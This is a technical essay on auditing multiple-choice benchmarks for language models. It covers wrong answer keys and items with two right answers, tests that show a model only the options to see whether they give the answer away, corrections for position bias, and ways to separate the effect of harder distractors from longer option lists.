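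In Bayram's sample of 200 Turkish exam questions with five borrowed options, one reviewer's records put the share with a defensible borrowed option at about 16%, and the other's put it at about 6%. The ceiling is therefore about 92% or 97%. GPT-6 Astra lost 10.6 points when the options were added. If the questions it answered were typical, second right answers could explain anything from a third to three-quarters of that loss, depending on whose records are used.

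Even those two figures are not independent, because the reviewers reconciled their records and used the other reviewer's answers in some corrections. The reviewers were native speakers but not subject experts, and Bayram could not establish whether they had used AI tools. After the corrections, 25 questions in the second set of records remained unresolved.

### Repairs that add new flaws

Educators have long had written rules for avoiding such faults, and Balepur and colleagues argue that benchmark builders should use them to make sure distractors are actually wrong. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models as judges to do part of this checking. It looks for three kinds of flaw: questions that already appear online, options that give the answer away, and writing errors, which it checks against 19 rules from education research. Its developers compared the models' judgments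 with human annotations and then audited 12 benchmarks.

The audit included benchmarks that other researchers had tried to repair. Where they had used distractors written by language models, accuracy fell as intended, but some of the new distractors were implausible and others were also correct answers. A second correct answer makes an item unfairly hard, so a repaired benchmark can produce lower scores even if many of its new distractors are implausible and make their items easier.

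### Errors in MMLU

Some questions were defective before anyone changed their distractors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-examine 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. These questions make up MMLU-Redux, which Song and Park used to test their flaw detector. The experts checked, in order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, how many options were right, and whether the answer key was correct. Where they could, they traced the question to its original source.

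| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| More than one right answer | 1.54% |
| Wrong key | 1.42% |
| No right answer | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |
| Any of these | 6.49% |

A perfect solver would score about 97% if it lost every question with a wrong answer key or no right answer, and half of those with several right answers. If it also lost all the unclear questions, it would score about 94%. A model that scores 99% on the whole of MMLU would probably have memorised some of the benchmark's errors.

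The estimate for multiple right answers depends heavily on one subject. Professional law makes up 11% of MMLU, and 11 of its 100 sampled questions had more than one right answer. Those 11 questions account for about 1.2 of the 1.54 percentage points. Many legal questions have different answers in different jurisdictions, and the stems in this subject often do not specify which one applies. An evaluator who adds closer distractors to such a stem is likely to add another answer that is right in some jurisdiction.

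Error rates also vary widely between subjects, so a benchmark's average error rate can hide a subject that is barely usable. Experts found faults in 57 of the 100 virology questions, 33 of which had a wrong answer marked as correct, and in none of the philosophy questions.

Gema and colleagues report that removing faulty questions changed the ranking of models. In virology, one Llama model rose from 16th place to a tie for first. But only 43 virology questions remained, so each was worth 2.3 percentage points, and just three questions separated the best of the ten models compared from the worst. In human sexuality, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 37% to 94%. Only 17 of the 100 questions in that subject were faulty, and removing them could not raise the score that much, so something else must have differed between the two scores.

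In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, or even better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the answer keys. But most of the faulty questions in these two subjects have several right answers, so a simpler possibility is that the models matched the key without having seen the questions before.

### Audits of harder benchmarks

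Difficult questions are harder to check, because fewer people can answer them and a low score looks normal. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 expert-level questions, not all of them multiple choice. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) could confirm only 668 of them without changes, revised another 1,143 and left the remaining 689 as uncertain.

Most models gained between 7 and 10 points on the corrected version. On questions whose text or answer had changed, the gains were 30 to 40 points. The ratio suggests that such corrections affected about a quarter of the questions used in the comparison. The other revisions changed only the worked solutions, which do not affect scores. Even so, the benchmark's errors partly explain why the best of these models scored no higher than 40%.

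In *From Small to Large* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 medical questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models in the study missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve got right. The auditor saw neither the models' answers nor which group a question came from. It chose its own answer before rating the answer key, and the possible ratings included one for questions where another option was equally defensible.

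Of the 136 initial objections, 125 held up on a second review. Removing the questions they applied to raised every model's score by two to three points and left the order almost unchanged. The defects therefore matter little for ranking models, but they matter more for measuring a competence gap, because defects that lower every model's score by about the same amount look just like a difficulty that all models share.

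An audit by a model can also repeat the mistakes of the models it is checking. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight chose the same "wrong" option. The auditor's objection stood in 59 of these cases, and in 45 it gave the same answer as those models. The keys may well be wrong, but all these systems could have learned the same error from similar training data. The researchers released the flagged questions for doctors to review.

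### Choosing which items to check first

Expert time is expensive, so evaluators often start by checking the items that models answer in unusual ways. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a simple version of this for statistics exams. The researchers took every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and compared it with the original exam materials. They found two wrong answer keys among 25 questions in one high-school exam and none in the other two exams.

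The rule catches wrong keys because good models all miss those questions. It works poorly for questions with two right answers, which good models should be marked right on about half the time. If ten models each chose at random between the two answers, the chance that at most one would match the key is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. A split among strong models between the same two options is a better warning sign for these questions. *From Small to Large* covers both cases by auditing the questions on which the leading models disagreed as well as those that every model missed.

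*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses statistical patterns in models' answers to select suspicious questions for experts to review. The experts found invalid questions in GSM8K and in MMLU's high-school mathematics section that an earlier revision of both had missed, so a benchmark that has been revised once may need revising again. Questions that these patterns don't flag could still be invalid. Song and Park likewise recommend using their own signals only to decide which questions people should review first.

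An evaluator therefore needs experts to check a random sample of items as well as the suspicious ones. If they find no defects in a random sample of *n* items, the true defect rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 3% for a sample of 100 items and about 11% for a sample of 25.

### A procedure for checking both versions

These audits suggest the following order of work for a benchmark with an easy and a hard setting:

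1. Experts answer the items without seeing the key or any model's answer. They may mark several options as right, or none. No expert sees both versions of a stem, because the key is the only option that appears in both. Half the experts get the easy version of each stem and half get the hard one.
2. A second reviewer, who knows the key, makes the best case for each distractor and cites a source where possible. Another expert decides whether the case holds.
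3. The evaluator calculates, for each setting, the experts' scores, how often two of them chose the same option, and the share of items with a distractor that someone successfully defended.
4. The evaluator removes contested items from both settings, following a rule written down before anyone looked at the models' scores.
5. The evaluator recalculates the models' scores on the remaining items and publishes the scores from before and after the removal.

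Having reviewers argue for each distractor catches errors that blind solving misses. Someone who recognises Canberra as a right answer may choose it without considering whether parliament ever sat in Melbourne. A clever reviewer can make a sound item look doubtful, so someone else has to judge the argument. Having reviewers argue for the easy distractors too provides a control. If they successfully defend 8% of easy distractors that are plainly wrong, their standard is too loose.

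If an item is removed from only one version of the test, the two versions no longer share the same stems, and the gap between their scores no longer comes from the distractors alone. Suppose a model scores 95% on the easy version of 400 items and 80% on the hard version. Experts contest 60 of the hard items, 25 of which the model answered correctly. On the other 340, its hard score is 87%. If it still scores 95% on the easy versions of those 340 items, removing the contested items from both versions shrinks the gap from 15 points to 8.

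Test builders can instead repair an item by deleting the offending distractor, as Wang and colleagues had experts do for MMLU-Pro. This saves the question but leaves items with different numbers of options. Writing a new distractor keeps the number constant, but the new one needs the same checks. Either repair changes the prompt, so the model must be run again, whereas removing whole items only requires recalculating the score from saved answers. Bayram recommends adding fewer options, or rejecting the question, when a builder cannot find five that are definitely wrong.

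Removing every disputed item can also erase a real difference between the settings, because experts sometimes dispute an item because it is hard. Publishing scores with and without the disputed items lets readers see how much of the gap depends on them.

### What disagreement between experts means

Suppose two experts know the subject perfectly but choose independently and at random when an item has two defensible answers. They will agree on every item with one right answer and on half of the rest, so their expected agreement is also 1 − v/2. Under these assumptions, 90% agreement would mean that a fifth of the items have two defensible answers.

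Real experts also make mistakes, and the agreement percentage does not separate those mistakes from items with more than one right answer. On OMNIVCBench, two experts chose the same option only about two-thirds of the time on average. Taken literally, the formula would imply that most items have two right answers, which is hard to believe because three annotators had approved every item. Much of the disagreement more likely comes from gaps in the experts' knowledge.

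High agreement between experts doesn't guarantee that a question has one right answer. Two experts who trained with the same textbook may share a misconception or prefer the same answer to an ambiguous question. The question then looks sound because neither of them saw the alternative.

If similar experts agree on 97% of the items with easy distractors and 75% of those with hard ones, the stems are probably clear enough and the new distractors are causing the disagreement. The experts' reasons can then help explain it. If they split between the key and one distractor and both sides can cite a source, the item probably has two right answers. If they choose several different options and say they were guessing, they probably lack the knowledge the item tests, and the evaluator needs better-qualified experts.

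Experts can also disagree about whether an item is valid. In *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), two experts reviewed 150 machine-written questions about British public health guidance. They agreed on 81% of them, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between two raters as Fleiss' kappa does for larger groups, was only 0.39. These two values imply that chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement. Most of the questions were acceptable, so two careless reviewers who approved nearly everything would often agree.

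If the two experts rejected about the same number of questions, those figures imply that each rejected only about half of the questions the other did. One expert's judgment would therefore have been a poor basis for deciding which questions were bad. The researchers brought in a third expert and settled every disagreement by discussion.

Agreement on validity also depends on the subject. Gema and colleagues tested five error-prone MMLU subjects, and kappa for whether a question had any fault was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. People can usually agree on whether the key is right when they can work out the answer, but in other subjects some items will stay in doubt however long experts discuss them. Zhai and colleagues keep such questions in a separate group and note why each is uncertain and what kind of specialist might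 resolve it.

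## Checking whether the options alone give the answer away

An item can have exactly one right answer and still give that answer away in its options. Experts who read the stem first may not notice, because they already know which option is right. To check, an evaluator shows a model the options without the stem and asks which is most likely to be correct. If nothing in the options points to the right answer, the model's accuracy should be close to chance.

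Harder distractors do not necessarily lower a model's accuracy when it sees only the options. In the easy version of the question about Australia's capital, the options are Cairo, Canberra, Paris and Tokyo. All four are national capitals, so there is little reason to pick Canberra without seeing the question. In the hard version, the options are Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Brisbane, and anyone who knows Australia can guess both the missing question and its answer.

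Researchers had long trained classifiers on part of an item. Zellers and colleagues, for example, trained BERT on SWAG's endings alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (*Artifacts or Abduction*, 2024) showed that language models can do well without such training. They gave four open models only the options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, with 5 to 25 solved examples in the prompt. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models beat a baseline that always chose the most common position of the correct answer. Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline.

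Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 newer models on ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA without the question stems. All 12 also scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

### What a high options-only score can mean

A model may have memorised the items. To test this in 2024, Balepur and colleagues gave models each question stem with either four identical copies of the right answer or four blanks as the options. Only a model that had memorised the letter of the right answer could beat the baseline, and this happened just once, by a small margin. The test would not detect a model that had memorised the wording of the right answer but not its letter.

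They also asked models to judge each option separately as true or false, then calculated the score each model would get by guessing among the options it judged true. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so comparing the options must have helped.

Some models shown only the answer options work out the missing question. In a 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues read 180 reasoning traces from three models on ARC. One model picked 1.5 from a list of numbers because it was the "messiest", which requires no science. In other traces, models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, or guessed the question and answered it. When a model guessed the question and picked the correct answer, its guess matched the original question's meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong option. The researchers treat this as soft evidence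 because a trace may not describe how a model reached its answer.

A high options-only score therefore doesn't prove that an item is badly written. *BenchMarker*, the auditing tool, prompts the model to guess the missing question as well as the answer, then uses a second prompt to check whether the guess is close to the original. This helps to distinguish answers based on superficial cues from informed guesses. In one ARC item, the question is what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. From the options alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle.

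A high score from the options alone also does not show that a model ignores the stem when it can see it. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) compares model rankings on a question collection with rankings on a companion set designed to test for this shortcut. The rankings did not mainly reflect the models' ability to answer from the options alone.

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, measured the influence of the stem more directly. They took a model's two highest-scoring options and calculated how far the first led the second, with and without the stem. They counted a decision as driven by the options if more than half of the lead remained without the stem. Roughly 20% to 40% of decisions met this criterion when the prompt listed all the options. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the figure was 24%, and the model was right in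 60% of those cases, compared with 70% of the others.

Their alternative score rewards an option for how much the stem raises its probability, relative to the largest possible rise:

score = (log P(with stem) − log P(without stem)) / (−log P(without stem))

An option that rises from 10% to 30% scores 0.48, while one that rises from 50% to 60% scores 0.26. The method would therefore select the first option even though the model gives the second twice the probability. The method is good at rejecting irrelevant options. When Cho and colleagues replaced one HellaSwag distractor with "Hello, everyone." and scored each option as a continuation of the text, ordinary scoring selected the greeting 93% of the time and their method selected it less than 0.2% of the time. However, the method needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

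### Whether harder benchmarks give less away

Studies disagree about whether MMLU-Pro's options give less away than MMLU's. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared the two after rescaling options-only accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1:

rescaled accuracy = (N × accuracy − 1) / (N − 1)

Every model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, including those not specially trained to reason. Nearly all the models without that training did worse with MMLU-Pro's options alone than with MMLU's, though most still beat chance. The models trained to reason, known as reasoning models, gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than the others did from MMLU's.

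In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on options without stems and found the opposite difference between the benchmarks. On items held back from training, the model scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, or 0.19 and 0.34 on the rescaled measure. Without that training, it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

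Prompting a model with only the options shows which cues it already uses, while training it on them can reveal cues it would otherwise miss. GPT-4-Turbo wrote most of MMLU-Pro's additional distractors, so a trained classifier may have learned to recognise its style. The benchmarks also contain partly different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new distractors.

A benchmark can pass one version of the test and fail the other. GoldenSwag is a selection of HellaSwag items meant to have fewer faults. Models prompted without the stems score lower on it than on the full benchmark, but the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options alone scored higher, with 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

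### Filtering 11,990 exam items with one model

Removing the items that a model can answer without the stem might repair a test. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 four-option items from a Ukrainian exam for candidates to the appellate courts. One item asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". Someone who knows the civil code may recognise the legal wording without seeing the stem.

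The filter used Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, in three steps:

1. Show Haiku the four options in random order, without the stem, and record whether it picks the key.
2. Run eight such trials for each item, drawing a new random order each time.
3. Reject the item if Haiku picks the key at least five times, or if fewer than six replies contain a readable letter.

Shuffling stops a position habit from affecting the expected number of hits. A model that always answers A will be right whenever the key lands there, which happens a quarter of the time. For an item without cues, the probability of five or more hits is

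P = Σ C(8, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(8−k), for k from 5 to 8

The rule wrongly rejects about 2.7% of items whose options don't give the answer away. It also misses many items that do leak the answer. If a model shown only the options picks an item's key half the time, the item has only a 36% chance of being rejected.

Haiku chose the key in 38.3% of all trials, but its accuracy varied widely between items. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items, where chance predicts fewer than one, and wrong all eight times on 3,517, where chance predicts about 1,200. It therefore often preferred a distractor consistently.

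The filter kept 8,128 items. Haiku scored 20.4% on them without the stems, with the options in their published order. This is below chance because the filter removed the items where Haiku favoured the key, leaving those where it favoured a distractor. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items.

Other models could also often answer the rejected items from the options alone. On a sample of 200 of these items, 11 of the 12 other models first tested scored between 52% and 79%. GPT-5.6 scored 78.9%, which implies an options-only accuracy of about 60% on the whole exam. Discarding the rejected items, a third of the exam, therefore lowered GPT-5.6's options-only accuracy by only about 9 points.

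The filter also affected models unequally, as in Phang and colleagues' experiments. Most of the 12 models chose the same option as Haiku 42% to 53% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their choices were unrelated. GPT-5.6 did so only 35% of the time, which may help explain why the filter lowered its score less than it lowered most other models' scores.

These results come from one exam and one filtering model, so they don't show that every such filter will fail. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer items will pass. No lawyers took the test without the stems, so it is unclear whether only language models can use the cues or any well-informed reader could.

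### Correcting for position habit

A model can beat 25% without using the content of the options if the key appears more often in its favourite position. In the published order of the 8,128 items, the key is at A in 29.0%, at B in 24.5%, at C in 24.1% and at D in 22.3%. Ovcharov calculates what a model's position habit would earn by multiplying the share of its answers at each position by the share of keys there:

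score from habit = p_A g_A + p_B g_B + p_C g_C + p_D g_D

Here *p* is the share of the model's answers at each position, and *g* is the share of correct answers there. Llama 3.1 8B answers A 92% of the time, and A is correct for 29.0% of questions, so A contributes 0.92 × 29.0%, or 26.7%. The other positions bring the total to 28.7%. The model's actual score is 29.2%, an excess of only 0.5 points.

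| Model | Answers at A | Options-only accuracy | Expected from habit | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

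Without the correction, Llama would seem to get more from the options than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of the 18 models not used in the filtering, only the first four in the table had an excess above 3.1 points.

A stronger check puts the key in each position in turn and keeps the distractors in the same relative order. If a model ignores the content, its accuracy with the key at A equals how often it answers A, and the same is true for the other positions. The four accuracies must then add up to 100%, so their average is 25% even if the model strongly favors some positions.

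Ovcharov ran this check on 400 of the filtered items. Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% with the key at A and 65.0% with the key at D, so its position bias was very strong. But it averaged 35.7% across the four key positions, above the 25% expected by chance, so it was also using the content. GPT-5.6 averaged 50.2%, and its accuracy barely changed with the key's position. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which is within sampling error of chance.

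The check requires one run per position, so a ten-option item needs ten runs. Shuffling the options takes less compute and also balances out a model's tendency to favor certain positions. Neither method removes a cue in an option's wording, because the wording moves with the option.

### What the models may have recognised

Simple cues explain little of how the options alone give the answer away. Always choosing the option with the most words would score 30.1% on the full exam, and always choosing the longest would score 27.8%.

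Quotation from the law may give away more answers than Ovcharov suggests. A program searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option. In 19.6% of items it found a match for exactly one option, and that option was the key 65.1% of the time. Ovcharov gives the program's accuracy as 12.8%, but this counts every other item as wrong. Guessing on those items would raise the expected score to about 33%, not far below Haiku's 38.3%. In a small pilot, however, neither Haiku nor Sonnet did clearly better on items whose keys quoted the law.

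The exam and its answers have been public since July 2024, so some models may have seen them in training. When Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked for its wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost exactly in 8.6% of the cases tested. When shown only the options, the model was no more accurate on those items than on others, but there were too few of them to rule out a moderate effect.

Reasoning before answering helps little when models see only the options. When Sonnet 4.6 was told to reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with the question stems. Without them it rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, which was not a statistically significant increase. In 2025 experiments by Balepur and colleagues, reasoning improved accuracy in 27 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark with the stems, but in only 15 without them.

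Raman and colleagues found that when models saw only the options, even the weakest reasoning model scored higher than every non-reasoning model. The other models also wrote out their reasoning in this test, so the advantage may come from the reasoning models' training.

### Two repairs that changed the distractors

If the key stands out as the only true statement of law, replacing the distractors with other true statements should hide it. Ovcharov tried this on 197 items, using keys from other items in the same legal field, matched for type and length. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8% when it saw only the options, but only from 79.2% to 74.6% when it also saw the stems.

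Sonnet's score of 16.8% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the new distractors reversed the cue without removing it. They were chosen for their similarity to the stem, so they resembled one another and left the key as the odd one out. A test-taker could exploit this by avoiding the option that looked best, but would gain little. Rejecting Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three would score (100 − 16.8) / 3, or 27.7%. Looking directly for the odd one out might work better, but Ovcharov did not test that.

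A model that writes new distractors may add cues that it can later recognise. On 113 items, Sonnet's options-only accuracy was 27.4% with the original distractors and 38.1% with ones it had written. The sample was too small to establish a difference, but evaluators can avoid the risk by writing distractors with a model from a family they don't intend to test.

### Options that only point to the stem

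In some item formats, the options contain almost nothing that could give the answer away. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from law exams at the University of Zurich. Its multiple-choice stems contain numbered statements, and the options name combinations of them, such as "i and iii". The wrong options are drawn at random from the incorrect combinations.

Ovcharov ran the options-only test on LEXam's 1,655 four-option items. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%, compared with 80.8% and 64.2% when they saw the stems. Sampling error would not usually put a score this far below the 25% expected by chance, so a small position bias or misleading cue may remain. GPT-5.6 had no advantage on these items without the stems, although it answered half the filtered Ukrainian items correctly that way.

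The comparison involves only two benchmarks, but the explanation is convincing because "i and iii" means nothing without the list. But the format makes it harder to build easy and hard settings, because the content a test-taker must judge is in the stem.

Changing which combinations appear would alter the difficulty while keeping the stem, but it could bring the cue back. Suppose the key is "i and ii", and a builder chooses the closest wrong combinations: "i", "ii" and "i, ii and iii". Statements i and ii each appear in three of the four options, and iii appears in one. A test-taker who picks the option that combines the two most common statements will find the key without reading any of the statements. The same can happen with ordinary options if every distractor changes a different detail of the key.

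### Running the test in both settings

New distractors can add or remove cues, which can change the competence gap, the difference between a model's scores in the easy and hard settings. Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers in both settings and, on the remaining items, matches its options-only accuracy. If that accuracy is 50% in the easy setting and 25% in the hard one, the model will score 90% and 85%, so the lost cues alone create a gap of 5 points. If the hard distractors add cues instead and the two options-only accuracies are swapped, the model will score 5 points higher in the hard setting.

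Options-only accuracy differs by 25 points in this example, but the cues change the full score by only 5 points because they help only on the 20% of items the model doesn't know. Subtracting options-only accuracy from the full score would overcorrect. Their effect on the full score would be even smaller if the cues mostly gave away answers the model already knew.

Showing a model only the options can also reveal weaknesses in distractors that look hard. In the OMNIVCBench item, for example, the five distractors are nearly identical, which makes the correct answer stand out. Li and colleagues removed the figures in one experiment but kept the question stems, so it doesn't measure this cue.

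An evaluator should run the test with every model in the comparison, since GPT-5.6 may be able to infer many answers from options that don't help Haiku at all. The correct option should be in the same position in both settings, or in each position equally often. With 400 items, the standard error around a score of 25% is about 2.2 points, which is large enough to hide a small leak of the answers. With Ovcharov's 8,128 items, it is about 0.5 points.

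If the options alone give away an item's answer in only one setting, the evaluator can remove the item from both settings, or replace its distractors in that setting and repeat this test and the expert checks. As with other filters, the model used to select items for removal should not be among the models compared.

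## Measuring the gap between the easy and hard versions

Once both versions of a test have passed these checks, an evaluator can measure how much the distractors affect the score. The basic comparison gives the easy and hard versions the same number of options. Some published comparisons also add options, which mixes the effect of harder distractors with the effect of having more of them.

Four measurements are enough to separate the effect of distractor difficulty from the effect of list length. The evaluator tests easy and hard distractors, each with a short list and a long one. For every trial, the evaluator draws distractors at random from the easy or hard pool and shuffles the options. A single draw might include an option that every model wrongly picks, so the evaluator repeats the draw many times and averages the results. All the models should get the same draws, or some of the difference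 between them could be luck.

In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) surrounded a problem with other problems that the model had to ignore, and varied the number of these problems separately from their similarity to the target. Their longer prompts kept all the extra problems from the shorter ones and added more. In a multiple-choice test built this way, the 20-option version would keep all the options from the 10-option version, so a drop in accuracy between the two could not come from changes to the original ten.

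### Finding one mistake among 4 to 100 sentences

Nahyun Lee and Guijin Son used this kind of design in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*. They gave models a list of Korean sentences and asked which one contained a spelling or spacing mistake, such as a space before the word for "than", which Korean attaches to the preceding noun. The incorrect sentence is the key, and the correct sentences are the distractors.

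This task makes it easy to draw distractors repeatedly, because any correct sentence can serve as a distractor for any key. An ordinary benchmark would need a separate pool for every stem, since Melbourne works as a distractor for a question about Australia's capital but not for one about photosynthesis.

Lee and Son started with 1,002 candidate sentences and kept 750 after running three spell checkers and removing forms on which style guides differ. A sentence could be a wrong option only if all three checkers accepted it, and the correct option only if all three flagged it. They then used a formula to sort the sentences into four difficulty levels. The *Easy* pool contains the two easiest levels, and the *Full* pool all four.

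The researchers made 30 incorrect sentences and used them as the keys throughout. They tested five models with lists of 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 options and ran 1,000 trials for each key, so each score in the table below is an average of 30,000 answers.

| Model | Easy, 4 options | Full, 4 options | Easy, 100 options | Full, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-preview | 99.98% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 85.7% |
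| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 99.5% | 97.3% | 98.1% | 71.7% |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 56.6% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 98.9% | 92.6% | 80.0% | 21.2% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 99.8% | 81.2% | 71.4% | 14.0% |

In the first column, only about two points separate the best model from the worst. EXAONE is second in that column and last in the other three. A.X-4.0 is last in the first column but beats both HyperCLOVAX and EXAONE by more than 30 points on the hardest version.

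EXAONE loses 86 points between the first column and the last. If the evaluator changes the pool first, the harder distractors account for 19 of those points and the longer list for 67. If the evaluator lengthens the list first, the longer list accounts for 28 points and the harder distractors for 57. Each change lowers the score more when it is made second, so no single division of the 86 points is correct, and publishing all four scores avoids having to choose one.

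### Adjusting scores for chance

Blind guessing scores 25% with four options and 1% with 100, so part of any fall between them is simply a loss of lucky guesses. *Chance-normalised accuracy* removes this difference with the rescaling that Raman and colleagues applied to options-only scores, where guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. With *A* for accuracy and *N* for the number of options,

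NA = (A − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

For EXAONE with the Full pool, the two values are

NA₄ = (0.8119 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.749

NA₁₀₀ = (0.1401 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 0.131

NA equals the average mark per question under *formula scoring*, an old exam rule that gives one point for a right answer and deducts 1/(N − 1) for a wrong one (*Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*). *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies the rescaling question by question because its questions have different numbers of options.

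Lee and Son combine the two values into a *Bubble Index*, the share of chance-normalised accuracy that disappears when the list grows from 4 options to 100:

BI = 1 − NA₁₀₀ / NA₄

The formula also adds a millionth to NA₄ to avoid dividing by zero. With the Full pool, the index for EXAONE is 1 − 0.131/0.749, or 0.82, and the other models range from 0.13 for Gemini-3-Pro to 0.77 for HyperCLOVAX. With the Easy pool, the index is 0.02 or less for the Gemini models and A.X-4.0, 0.19 for HyperCLOVAX and 0.29 for EXAONE.

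Lee and Son read a high index as a "competence bubble", meaning that the four-option score overstated what the model could do. But the adjustment removes only blind guessing. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of marking methods, reports that the main criticism of such corrections is that they assume a person either knows the answer completely or guesses at random. If that were true of EXAONE, it would know 74.9% of the answers and guess the rest, so it would score 75% with 100 options and its index would be 0.

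An index above 0 therefore shows that a model sometimes rules out some of the distractors, or leans toward one option, without being sure, as nearly every test-taker does. To judge whether an index of 0.82 is surprising, an evaluator needs to know how far the score of a model with partial knowledge would normally fall.

### How far small errors add up

The elimination formula from the opening section gives one forecast of the 100-option score, assuming that only the number of distractors changes. The calculation fits *e*, the probability of eliminating each distractor, to the four-option score and then applies the formula to 100 options. Lee and Son published the scores but did not make this comparison or calculate the forecasts in this section.

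The opening section's signal detection account gives a second forecast. The answerer picks the sentence that gives the strongest impression of being wrong, and the key's impression is stronger than a distractor's by an average of *d*. *Does stochastic resonance improve performance for individuals with higher autism-spectrum quotient?*, a study of human perception, gives the standard formula for accuracy:

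accuracy = ∫ Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x − d) dx

In this formula, φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability that one distractor's impression is below *x*. Raising Φ(x) to the power N − 1 gives the probability that all the distractors' impressions are below *x*.

Researchers have applied this model to language models, but only with short lists of options. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, converted scores on four-option trivia questions into values of *d*. A score of 80.4% corresponds to a *d* of 1.91, and 97.5% to 3.31. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, asked ten language models to pick their own answer from lists of two, three and five answers. For many of the language models, the results at all three lengths implied about the same underlying ability, but four language models departed from this pattern. Neither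 study tested whether the model holds for lists as long as 100 options.

The table shows both forecasts for the Full pool, each fitted only to the four-option score.

| Model | Fitted *e* | Elimination forecast for 100 | Signal detection forecast for 100 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-preview | 0.992 | 69% | 87% | 86% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.982 | 46% | 76% | 72% |
| A.X-4.0 | 0.923 | 13% | 46% | 57% |
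| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 0.949 | 19% | 56% | 21% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 0.862 | 7% | 31% | 14% |

No model did worse than the elimination formula predicts. EXAONE fell from 81% with 4 options to 14% with 100. The formula predicts an even lower score of 7%, because a model that wrongly keeps one distractor in seven has about 14 left on a list of 100. The formula also gives a Bubble Index of 0.92 for EXAONE and 0.30 for Gemini-3-Pro, both higher than the observed values of 0.82 and 0.13. Much of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from small error rates adding up, and doesn't require a model to behave differently on a long list.

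HyperCLOVAX and EXAONE look worse when compared with the signal detection forecasts. They scored 35 and 17 points below them, so if signal detection is right, something did get worse as the list of options grew. The two Gemini models scored within five points of their forecasts. Four-option scores alone can't show which forecasting method is right, so a large fall is weak evidence of a hidden defect unless it is larger than both methods predict.

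A.X-4.0 scored higher than both forecasts, probably because some mistakes are much easier for it to spot than others. Each forecast uses one value for all 30 incorrect sentences, which leaves out these differences. If the model always recognised 16 of the sentences and had an *e* of 0.82 on the other 14, it would score 89% with four options and 56% with 100, almost exactly as observed.

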